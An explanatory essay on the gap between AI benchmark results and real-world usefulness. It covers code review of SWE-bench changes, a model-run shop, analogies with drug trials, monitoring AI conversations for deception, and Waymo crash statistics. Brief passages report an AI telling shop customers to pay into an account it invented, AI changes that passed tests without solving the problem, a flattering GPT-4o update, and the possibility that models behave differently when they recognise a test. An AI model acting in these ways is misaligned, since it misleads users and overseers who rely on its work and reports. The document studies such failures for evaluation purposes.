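SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. In March 2026 METR published a study of whether maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, would want these changes. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all of the changes had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each one.

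METR's study was an expert review, not a live trial. The maintainers only said what they would have done, nobody used the resulting software, and METR did not compare programmers with and without AI.

Reviewers disagree, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as the best achievable result and scaled the AI's figures to match. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Replacing the automated tests with the maintainers' judgement lowered the models' average score by 24 percentage points, or by 35 without the correction.

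Many of the rejected changes worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not really solve the problem, or broke something else. METR thinks better prompts might fix much of the untidiness. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. A change that passes the tests without solving the problem is more troubling than an untidy one, because a company without careful reviewers may not notice.

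The automated tests could also be too strict. METR had the maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. So the tests made mistakes in both directions, but far more often in the AI's favour.

METR suggests that these findings make it slightly less surprising that AI slowed experienced developers down in its earlier trial. The best models at that time could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems on their own. If many of their solutions needed further work before anyone could use them, a developer might easily spend more time checking and repairing code than the AI had saved her.

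### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In results published in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. The average included some runs that failed completely, in which the model misunderstood when a delivery was due and never recovered.

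That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

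The simulated customers bought more or less according to price and other conditions. The real ones bargained, and since most of them worked for an AI company, they also enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. Customers elsewhere, such as in a railway station, might have caused fewer problems. The live trial also used a different model from the simulation, and it had only one shop, with no similar shop run by a human manager for comparison. Project Vend therefore shows that a model could fail in ways the simulation did not test, but not how much of the difference was due to real customers.

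In a later phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the business with better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The business lost money in far fewer weeks, though staff could still talk the model into bad deals. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

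### When gaps arise, and in which direction

In all four comparisons, the offline result gave too favourable an impression of how useful the system would be.

| Comparison | Newest models involved | What the more realistic setting added |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the last weeks only | Beginners and physical work |
| Health advice | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | Members of the public |
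| Programming | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | Maintainers' standards |
| Running a shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later Sonnet 4.5 | Customers who bargained |

The gaps were widest where the benchmark gave the model a complete, well-worded problem but live users had to supply the problem themselves and then use the answer. They seem smaller where the system does the whole job itself, as the robot did. OpenAI's fairly accurate replays of ChatGPT conversations fit this pattern, because they kept the users' own clumsy wording and tested only how the model would reply.

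Tests can also underestimate models. The exam-style health questions and OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings both made newer models look worse than they were, because the artificial set-up kept the models from showing something they could do.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often tests mislead. Researchers are more likely to run a trial, and journalists to report it, when they suspect that an impressive score overstates how well a system works. Nobody has run trials on a random sample of benchmarks.

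Overestimating usefulness also matters more for some decisions than for others. A health service that expected patients to do as well as the models alone would buy a product that might leave them worse off than if they had used a search engine. A regulator who took the virology score as a measure of how much AI helps novices would overestimate the danger and impose safeguards earlier than necessary. When the possible harm is an epidemic, acting too early is usually less harmful than acting too late.

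It would be riskier to keep relying on a trial's reassuring result after the models have changed. METR found weak signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, which would mean the gap was growing, but the signs largely vanished when it counted only the models that had been the best of their time. In biology, the gap may be closing. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters made a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models. They made that prediction before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, which reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. In 2025, 31 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for the DNA task used the wrong pieces or the wrong method. If newer models reliably correct those choices, 7% may be too low.

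## Where does the comparison with drug trials hold, and where does it fail?

The University of Oxford (2026), announcing the results of its trial of medical chatbots, called for real-world tests of such systems before deployment, like clinical trials for new medicines. An opinion column in Observer in October 2026 applied the comparison to the most capable AI models. Laboratories would still be free to develop them, as drug companies are to make new compounds, but would need a thorough safety evaluation before releasing them widely.

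People who compare AI testing to drug trials may mean that trials can justify relying on something nobody fully understands. They may also mean that AI should go through the same stages of testing as a drug. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt that those stages would work for AI.

### Relying on what nobody can explain

Some critics think doctors should not rely on AI systems, because even the designers often can't say how a system reaches a conclusion. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London replied that doctors already rely on many treatments they can't explain. For nearly a century they prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

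London described much medical knowledge, like the output of machine learning, as atheoretical (based on experience instead of theory), associationist (recording what goes together without establishing why) and opaque (nobody can see how the result comes about). He added that believing in an explanation can be worse than having none. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More developed cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

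London therefore thinks it endangers patients to prefer a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning. But he does not conclude that accuracy is enough. One model predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, and to require trials that compare it with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

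This is a good argument that warrant does not require an explanation, but a trial can replace an explanation only while the thing tested stays the same. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, so aspirin is like Peirce's copper. A chat assistant that its developer updates every few months is more like brass, and an explanation would help people judge whether an old result still applied to it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) similarly argues that opacity matters when it threatens generalisation or makes it harder for doctors and machines to decide well together. By that standard, lacking an explanation is a bigger problem for AI than for aspirin.

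### An analogy that suggests what to try

In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) use ideas from the philosopher Mary Hesse to analyse London's comparison. Hesse called the properties that two things share a positive analogy, and the properties that only one has, or that they have in different forms, a negative analogy. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed ways in which other planets resemble the Earth and concluded that living creatures might well inhabit them. He was inferring a further property from the shared ones, and an inference of this kind is strong only if the shared properties bring about the further one.

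On this reading, London argues that drugs and AI are both atheoretical, associationist and opaque, and that since randomised trials work for drugs, they will also work for AI. Ratti and Zuchowski reject this reading. Even for drugs, those three properties do not imply that trials will work, and doctors had to run trials to find out that they do. London's conclusion is also about a method of testing, whereas Reid's was about a feature of the planets themselves.

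They think the analogy is generative, meaning that it suggests a research strategy rather than a prediction. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating a four-letter code into a twenty-letter one, which let biologists borrow methods from code-breaking. Such borrowing can fail. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin championed a theory that treated atoms as vortices, but physicists learned nothing about what atoms are made of from methods for studying vortices.

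If Ratti and Zuchowski are right, the success of drug trials is a reason to try similar trials on AI, but very little evidence that they would be sufficient. It is also hard to tell in advance whether an analogy will be useful. Ratti and Zuchowski acknowledge that scientists usually move on from failed analogies without writing them up, so nobody knows how often this kind of borrowing succeeds.

### Reliability of the whole process

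Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, a 2025 preprint of the same paper, works out a strategy in more detail. It starts from a point London made with the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, that a drug becomes a treatment only when doctors know the dose, the timing, the patients it suits and the effects to watch for. Kimmelman and London call this information an intervention ensemble. Researchers build it up by trial and error, and also look for the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful.

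Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble" for AI with three parts:

- *Boundaries* cover the intended users, the hardware and software, and the data on which the system learned.
- *Performance* covers the error rates, and which errors the developer chose to reduce at the cost of others.
- *Function* covers what the system is for. A tool that reliably informs a doctor's decision may be unreliable when it makes the decision.

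The ensemble has to show that the system works under the stated conditions and let a buyer judge whether a new setting meets those conditions. For example, a hospital considering an assistant that advises patients could compare its own patients, prompt and purpose with the documented ones.

This is a form of reliabilism. Kaas and Habli applied it to beliefs, while Ratti and Zuchowski apply it to the process that produces and documents a system, which is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of correct outputs. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) defends the related view that people are justified in believing a reliable system's outputs even if they can't trace how it computed them.

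Judging the process is attractive for AI partly because a process can outlast any one version of a product. If a company's way of building and testing assistants has worked well, the next assistant deserves some credit before anyone tries it. But the credit is limited, as Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic showed. A company may also change its training methods between versions, and it is unclear when the process still counts as the same one. The preprint gives examples of what developers should document, but does not specify how much each item should raise confidence.

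### What randomisation does not fix

Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, accept that an unbiased estimate of a system's effect needs random assignment and a control group. They criticize these trials for biases that arise after assignment. A drug acts on the patient's body, while an AI system that reads scans acts through a doctor, who may ignore it, compete with it or rely on it too much.

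Genin and Grote discuss seven completed randomised trials of medical AI in real clinics, which a 2020 commentary had counted. Most had many patients but few doctors, and five had between four and eight doctors each. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors and randomly assigns the AI to three of the six. There is a 1 in 10 chance that all the senior doctors will end up in the same group. This could distort the result badly, because experience changes how doctors respond to AI. In one study they cite, AI helped inexperienced dermatologists considerably and experienced ones only slightly. When the experienced ones were already confident of a diagnosis, AI made them less accurate. A better design randomises each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the system.

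Blinding is harder than in a drug trial, because doctors notice whether a computer is advising them. One team tested a system that points out growths during bowel examinations. To hide who was getting real help, they gave the control group a sham system that pointed out bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that this compares AI assistance with sabotage and probably exaggerates the benefit. They suggest giving one group alerts from a hidden human expert and another group no help.

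Short trials mostly measure a system's effect while doctors are still curious about it or wary of it, so Genin and Grote recommend longer trials that track how the effect changes. They also want researchers to study how the system altered diagnosis and treatment, which means observing the workplace as well as counting outcomes.

### From phase I to phase IV

Drug companies test a new compound on cells and animals, then on people in four phases. Genin and Grote mention a 2020 proposal by Yoonyoung Park and colleagues for similar phases in clinical AI. The table shows one way to match the stages of drug testing with those for AI.

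| Stage | What happens with a drug | Nearest equivalent for AI | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Tests on cells and animals | Offline tests | The model may recognise the test |
| Phase I | A few dozen people, to find a dose they tolerate | A few users under close supervision | AI has no obvious dose |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients, to look for signs of benefit | A pilot on the intended task | Many systems have no single task |
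| Phase III | A large randomised trial against a placebo or standard treatment | A large randomised trial against usual practice | The product may change before the trial ends |
| Phase IV | Monitoring after approval | Logs, complaints and incident reports | An update may create a new product |

AI systems have no dose to raise gradually, which is an important difference from drug trials. In a common design for phase I cancer trials, known as 3+3, three patients receive a low dose. If none has severe side effects, the next three receive a higher one. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose. If two or more patients at that dose have severe side effects, it is too high. This works because side effects generally get worse as the dose rises, so the effects of one dose give some warning of the effects of the next.

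An AI system's autonomy is probably the nearest equivalent to a drug's dose. A hospital might let an assistant draft messages for nurses to approve, then send routine messages itself, then change appointments. Each step limits how much can go wrong. But an assistant that can change appointments can cause kinds of harm that were impossible when it only wrote drafts, so good behaviour at one step tells us less about the next than a patient's response to a low dose tells us about a higher one.

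### Does "phase 1" mean anything for AI?

Google has tested AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms, in stages. Google Research describes studies with simulated cases and actors playing patients, then one in a working clinic, which it calls a milestone in its "evidence roadmap". TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that 98 patients in Boston used AMIE before an urgent appointment in the clinic study. According to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026), a doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it. The supervisors never had to, although they noted one invented fact and clarified something in five conversations.

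By the rule of three, 98 conversations without a stop are consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The study had no control group, so it could not show whether AMIE made patients better off.

The cancer doctor Vinay Prasad has ridiculed a recent AI trial in *The Lancet* for calling itself phase 1. He did not name the trial, but his description fits the AMIE study, which appeared in that journal and let a third party halt the AI. Prasad objected that nobody was looking for a dose. Patients already ask AI about their health, so he thinks a phase 1 trial makes as little sense as one of breathing air or eating oranges. He also complained that the models in such studies have changed by the time the results come out. He wants hospitals to test the belief that AI improves patients' outcomes by randomising patients and measuring something like length of stay or deaths within 30 days.

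Prasad is right about the label. A copy of the AMIE study's registry entry, published by Syfrah (2025), lists it as an observational cohort study, and Google's own term, "feasibility study", describes it well. Such studies are still useful even though chatbots are already widely used, because when people consult one at home, nobody records how often a doctor would have wanted to step in. The outcomes Prasad prefers also require very large trials. With the usual 80% power, detecting a fall in 30-day deaths from 5% to 4.5% would take about 28,000 patients per group. Before enrolling that many, a hospital would reasonably want evidence that the system does not cause trouble in one conversation in ten, which 98 supervised conversations can provide.

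### Choosing the outcome beforehand

Drug researchers register a trial's main outcome before they start, and AI researchers can adopt this practice almost unchanged. If investigators measure 20 independent outcomes and the system affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. Registration lets readers see whether the investigators picked a different main outcome afterwards.

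Registration has already helped with offline tests by letting readers see how OpenAI's team had revised its analysis of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Investigators testing an AI system have more to register than a drug's name and dose, because they need to fix the model version, the system prompt and the grading instructions. Genin and Grote describe additions to the standard guidelines for reporting trials. These additions ask researchers to specify how people interact with the system and to report cases in which it failed or misled clinicians.

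### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

A surrogate endpoint is a quantity researchers measure instead of the outcome that matters, because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The best-known warning about relying on one comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them because they believed the drugs would save lives.

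The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief. The investigators first gave patients the drugs to find those whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a placebo. In 1989 they stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on these drugs were dying. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

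The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate measure, in the same patients they later killed. Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could set off more dangerous rhythms. So a treatment's effect on a surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome, and a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough. Researchers can establish this only with trials that measure both. They have many such trials for blood pressure and strokes, which is why regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence for a new drug.

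Benchmark scores, user approval and diagnostic accuracy are all surrogates. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did well on user approval but served users badly. In Genin and Grote's medical example, the bowel-examination system led doctors to find more very small growths, but it is debatable whether finding these helps to prevent cancer. Doctors will probably treat any growth they find, and the treatment can harm the patient.

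CAST supports London's view that a convincing explanation is no substitute for a trial. But CAST exposed the drugs' danger because it counted deaths, and a randomised trial that counted only irregular heartbeats would have made the drugs look successful.

### Breast screening with AI

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening shows that researchers can test some AI systems much as they would test a drug. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read each of the others. The first results, published in 2023 and cited in Ratti and Zuchowski's preprint, covered 80,033 women. Radiologists found similar numbers of cancers under both procedures, and the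 AI greatly reduced their workload.

The trial's later reports, in 2025 and 2026, cover all the women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The extra cancers found at screening are only a surrogate for benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Cancers that appear between screenings are more informative, because screening missed them or they grew quickly. There were 12% fewer of these with AI (95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). This result showed that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin the team had set in advance, but it did not show that AI prevented such cancers. The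 trial has also not established whether fewer women will die.

The trial was possible because the AI had one narrow task, Sweden already had a standard procedure to compare it with, and the team could find out which women later developed cancer. The trial was also slow. The last of these women joined in December 2022, so the 2026 results describe software that was by then several years old.

### Most medical AI has no such trial

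Lunde (2026) reviewed the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Of the existing studies, 62% were observational. Lunde partly blames rules that let a company get clearance by comparing its device with one already on the market.

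The count may be somewhat too low, because Lunde searched one trial registry and one database of publications and could have missed trials recorded elsewhere. Deaths would also be an odd outcome to measure for software that only sharpens an image. But even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would have no evidence on patient outcomes.

Anyone who wants AI tested like drugs is therefore asking for more than American regulators usually require of medical AI. London excuses a lack of explanation when a trial has shown that something works, but nobody has run a trial for most of these devices.

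### Products that keep changing

MASAI's delay would be a much bigger problem for a chat assistant. Drug researchers have developed faster designs that may help. In an adaptive trial, investigators change the design according to rules they set beforehand, for example by dropping a treatment that does badly. A platform trial keeps running while treatments enter and leave it. Britain's RECOVERY, a platform trial, compared many COVID-19 treatments with usual care and showed within months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

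New versions of an AI system could enter a platform trial too, but each would need enough participants to detect an effect. A trial that enrolled 100 people a month, split equally between the current version and usual practice, could detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15% in about three months. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take almost nine months, and a company that updates its system every three months would have released two newer versions by then.

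Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu went further in 2025 by proposing "dynamic deployment". They would treat the model, its users and their way of working as one system, let it keep learning from use, and measure its results continuously. The trial would then test the procedure for updating the system instead of any single version. This fits well with reliabilism about the development process and has the same weakness. With no other evidence, nine good updates in a row would give only about a 91% chance that the tenth will be good.

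The FDA is more cautious. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, their risks and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works for foreseeable changes, such as retraining a system on images from a new scanner. It is less useful for a product built on another company's general-purpose model, because the supplier may change that model in ways the plan doesn't cover.

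### Uses that nobody listed

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but people ask a general-purpose assistant about anything. The best way to handle this difference is to approve uses instead of models, as under London's proposal to limit systems to tested tasks. Cancer researchers run basket trials, which test one drug on several kinds of cancer at once. Developers could similarly run trials of one assistant in a few especially common or dangerous uses, such as advice on drug doses.

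Most uses of an AI system would remain untested. This is also true of medicines to some extent, because doctors prescribe drugs for conditions that no regulator has approved them for. But a prescription requires a trained person to judge whether the drug suits the patient, whereas no such person judges whether a chatbot is suitable when someone asks it about chest pain.

### Opponents, and systems that notice the trial

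Some pathogens also adapt. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and flu viruses change so fast that manufacturers update the vaccine every year. They don't run a new trial of whether each update prevents illness, but rely largely on a manufacturing process with a long record. AI developers could treat routine security updates in the same way. Unlike viruses, however, people who attack an AI system deliberately search for its weakest point, and they can share a successful trick within hours. Ordinary trial participants have no reason to look for such tricks, so even a very large trial would provide little evidence about attacks, and red-teaming has to continue after release.

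Unlike a drug, an AI system may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Live trials have an advantage over offline tests here. If a clinic randomly chooses which patients get an AI assistant, the assistant talks to patients with real problems, and nothing in the conversation has to reveal the trial.

### Harm to outsiders, and to everyone at once

Most drug trials count what happens to the people who take the drug. A similar trial of an AI assistant that helped a user defraud his neighbours would record the user's satisfaction but miss the harm to the neighbours. Vaccine researchers partly address this problem with cluster trials of whole communities, in which they can also count infections among unvaccinated people. Developers could do the same for common harms such as fraud. They could not responsibly wait for a harm such as an epidemic to occur in a trial, so they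 have to argue from safeguards and from what the system can do.

Adding patients also strengthens the evidence from a drug trial because patients mostly react to a drug independently. All the users of an assistant depend on the same model, so a faulty update can affect them all overnight. Medicine has had this problem too. In April 1955 researchers announced that a huge field trial had shown that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. Later that month doctors discovered that some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. These batches gave polio to children who received them, and the children passed it on to relatives and neighbours. The trial's result was correct, but it did not cover the Cutter batches.

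The American authorities responded by tightening the tests on each batch, because a larger field trial would not have caught the fault. AI developers can likewise check every update, give it to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready. They can also act faster than a vaccine manufacturer, as OpenAI did when it began to withdraw the GPT-4o update after three days. But a gradual release only catches faults that appear quickly. If a fault appears only after a rare event or a newly discovered attack, the update will probably have reached everyone by then.

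## What can records of use after release show?

When a fault appears only after an update has reached everyone, the evidence has to come from monitoring logs, complaints, incident reports and, for some products, police files. These records cover enormous numbers of real users, including those who do things no tester thought of, so even rare faults can turn up.

People are not randomly assigned to use a released system, so its users may differ from other people in ways the system did not cause. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, which is often unknown or secret. And a failure enters the records only if a person or program notices it.

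### From flags to a rate

No company can have people read millions of conversations, so developers use a monitor, usually another AI model, to flag suspicious ones. The monitor is a measuring instrument, and it makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of real cases that it flags. Its false-positive rate *f* is the share of innocent conversations that it flags. If the true rate is π, the share of all conversations flagged is

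*o* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*,

and therefore

π = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose an assistant deceives its user in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of deceptions but wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. A million conversations would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deceptive conversations | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 honest conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 |

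The monitor flags about a hundred honest conversations for each deceptive one, so the share flagged is about a hundred times the true rate of deception. A developer that knew *f*, the share of honest conversations flagged, exactly could correct for this, but a tiny error in *f* makes the corrected rate badly wrong. If the developer believes *f* is 1% and it is really 1.01%, the corrected rate is 1 in 4,700, more than twice the true rate. If *f* is really 0.99%, the corrected rate is below zero. To measure *f* to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check nearly four million honest conversations.

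Having people review a random sample of the flags takes far less work than reviewing all 10,000. In a sample of 1,000 they would find about nine real deceptions, which suggests about 90 in the whole set. This estimate excludes false positives, but it also excludes the deceptions the monitor missed. Reading a sample of unflagged conversations would do little to reveal how many it missed, because only ten in 990,000 are deceptive. Planting known deceptions measures the monitor's sensitivity only to the kinds planted.

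A second source of cases can help estimate how many deceptions a monitor missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 deceptions that the monitor flagged and 20 that users complained about, with 12 on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 cases that users found, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all deceptions, there were about 100 in total. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the two sources are independent, but here they probably aren't, because both the monitor and users are more likely to catch crude lies. If so, the real total is higher than 100, and the subtlest deceptions may be on neither list.

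### What developers have counted

When Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts for ChatGPT after release, they published the share of replies that a grader model flagged. For extremism in GPT-5.4, the grader flagged 4.6 replies in 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 20,000 would produce about the same figure even if the model had never given an extremist reply. Such errors affect comparisons between releases less, as long as the grader makes the same mistakes about both.

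In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. If its method wrongly counted 1 user in 2,000, a third of the total would be mistakes. OpenAI also had clinicians judge the model's replies, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The estimate helps a company decide how much effort to put into helping these users, but it does not show whether ChatGPT made any of them better or worse, because people may already be in distress when they turn to it.

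Anthropic researchers reported in January 2026 on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used a model to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own, and compared its classifications with people's. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300. This figure counts potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what someone believed or did afterwards. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so a company that relied on complaints would have missed many of them. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,300 takes about 3,900 harmless conversations with no false flags.

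For agents, the unit of counting also matters. In February 2026 Anthropic described nearly a million actions that agents had taken through its programming interface. Claude classified 73% of them as involving a person in some way and 0.8% as irreversible. Anthropic could not reliably join these actions into complete tasks, so the figures don't show how many tasks included an irreversible step. In Anthropic's own coding tool, new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. This difference doesn't show whether people learn to trust the agent, or whether cautious people give up on it early and only the trusting ones become experienced.

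### 271 million miles without a driver

The records for automated driving are better. A crash leaves damage that other people can see, American law requires companies to report crashes, and one company, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive. Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities, and by June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

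| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row rests on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The gap is so large that the small count hardly matters. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99% after allowing for chance.

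The comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas, none of which gets much snow. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. It pools every version of the software because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. The results therefore describe the versions that drove those miles, and a buyer or regulator needs a further argument to apply them to the next version. Waymo says it relies on a safety case for that.

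### Which human drivers?

The human figures are estimates too. About 32% of injury crashes in the United States go unreported to police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark to include them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the available human mileage figures are annual averages.

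Waymo's researchers developed this method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Someone interviewed for The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that such an analysis would be more credible from anyone else, but said that nobody else had undertaken one.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined every federal report of a crash involving a highly automated car from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents and dropped those that happened off public roads, involved no real crash or had a person driving. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported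 the incident to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval from 60% to 75%).

For injury crashes, the two comparisons agree almost exactly overall, but not city by city.

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −81% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −76% |
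| Los Angeles | −65% | −77% |
| All areas studied | −82% | −81% |

The benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains less than a third of the gap in absolute terms.

since it would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's weighting favours the busy streets where its cars spend their time. Waymo comes out ahead on either benchmark, but anyone who quotes a percentage for San Francisco is also quoting a choice of map.

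The IIHS result depends even more on how the researchers read those crash descriptions. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in the sample. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than the human rate of 4.06, but that would be unfair because companies had to report even trivial scrapes and human drivers don't. Still, the researchers used their own judgement to exclude 308 crashes. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if they were wrong to exclude 139 of those, or 45%. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in crashes from all the companies, and found them in 16% of those they had coded "no" and 68% of those coded "yes". So they probably made some mistakes, but not nearly enough to reverse the result.

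Other differences are harder to remove. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Almost half of the Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the concern about empty cars, but it doesn't address the difference in road speeds.

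### Where the miles run out

Some outcomes are still too rare to measure precisely. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists for Waymo than for human drivers, but the estimate was based on three crashes, and its interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. With five times the mileage, Waymo counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark. The finding that Waymo crashed 3% more often than human drivers in Austin is based on two crashes.

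Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge from these records. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Koopman complained in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company was already claiming to save lives, which nobody could yet know. Waymo now says it has not driven enough to compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers. According to an opinion piece in City Journal, its cars had been in two fatal crashes over 220 million miles, and neither victim was riding in the Waymo. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about five over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have two or fewer about one time in seven, so the record is encouraging but weak evidence.

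Outsiders cannot calculate even a common crash rate for Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common measure to inconsistent reporting.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars that crashed, which doesn't require mileage data. But the mix can mislead if read as a rate. Front-to-rear collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of the human benchmark's, yet Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile. Their share is higher because Waymo's rate for other kinds of crash is lower than the benchmark's by an even larger percentage.

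### Three crashes against sixteen

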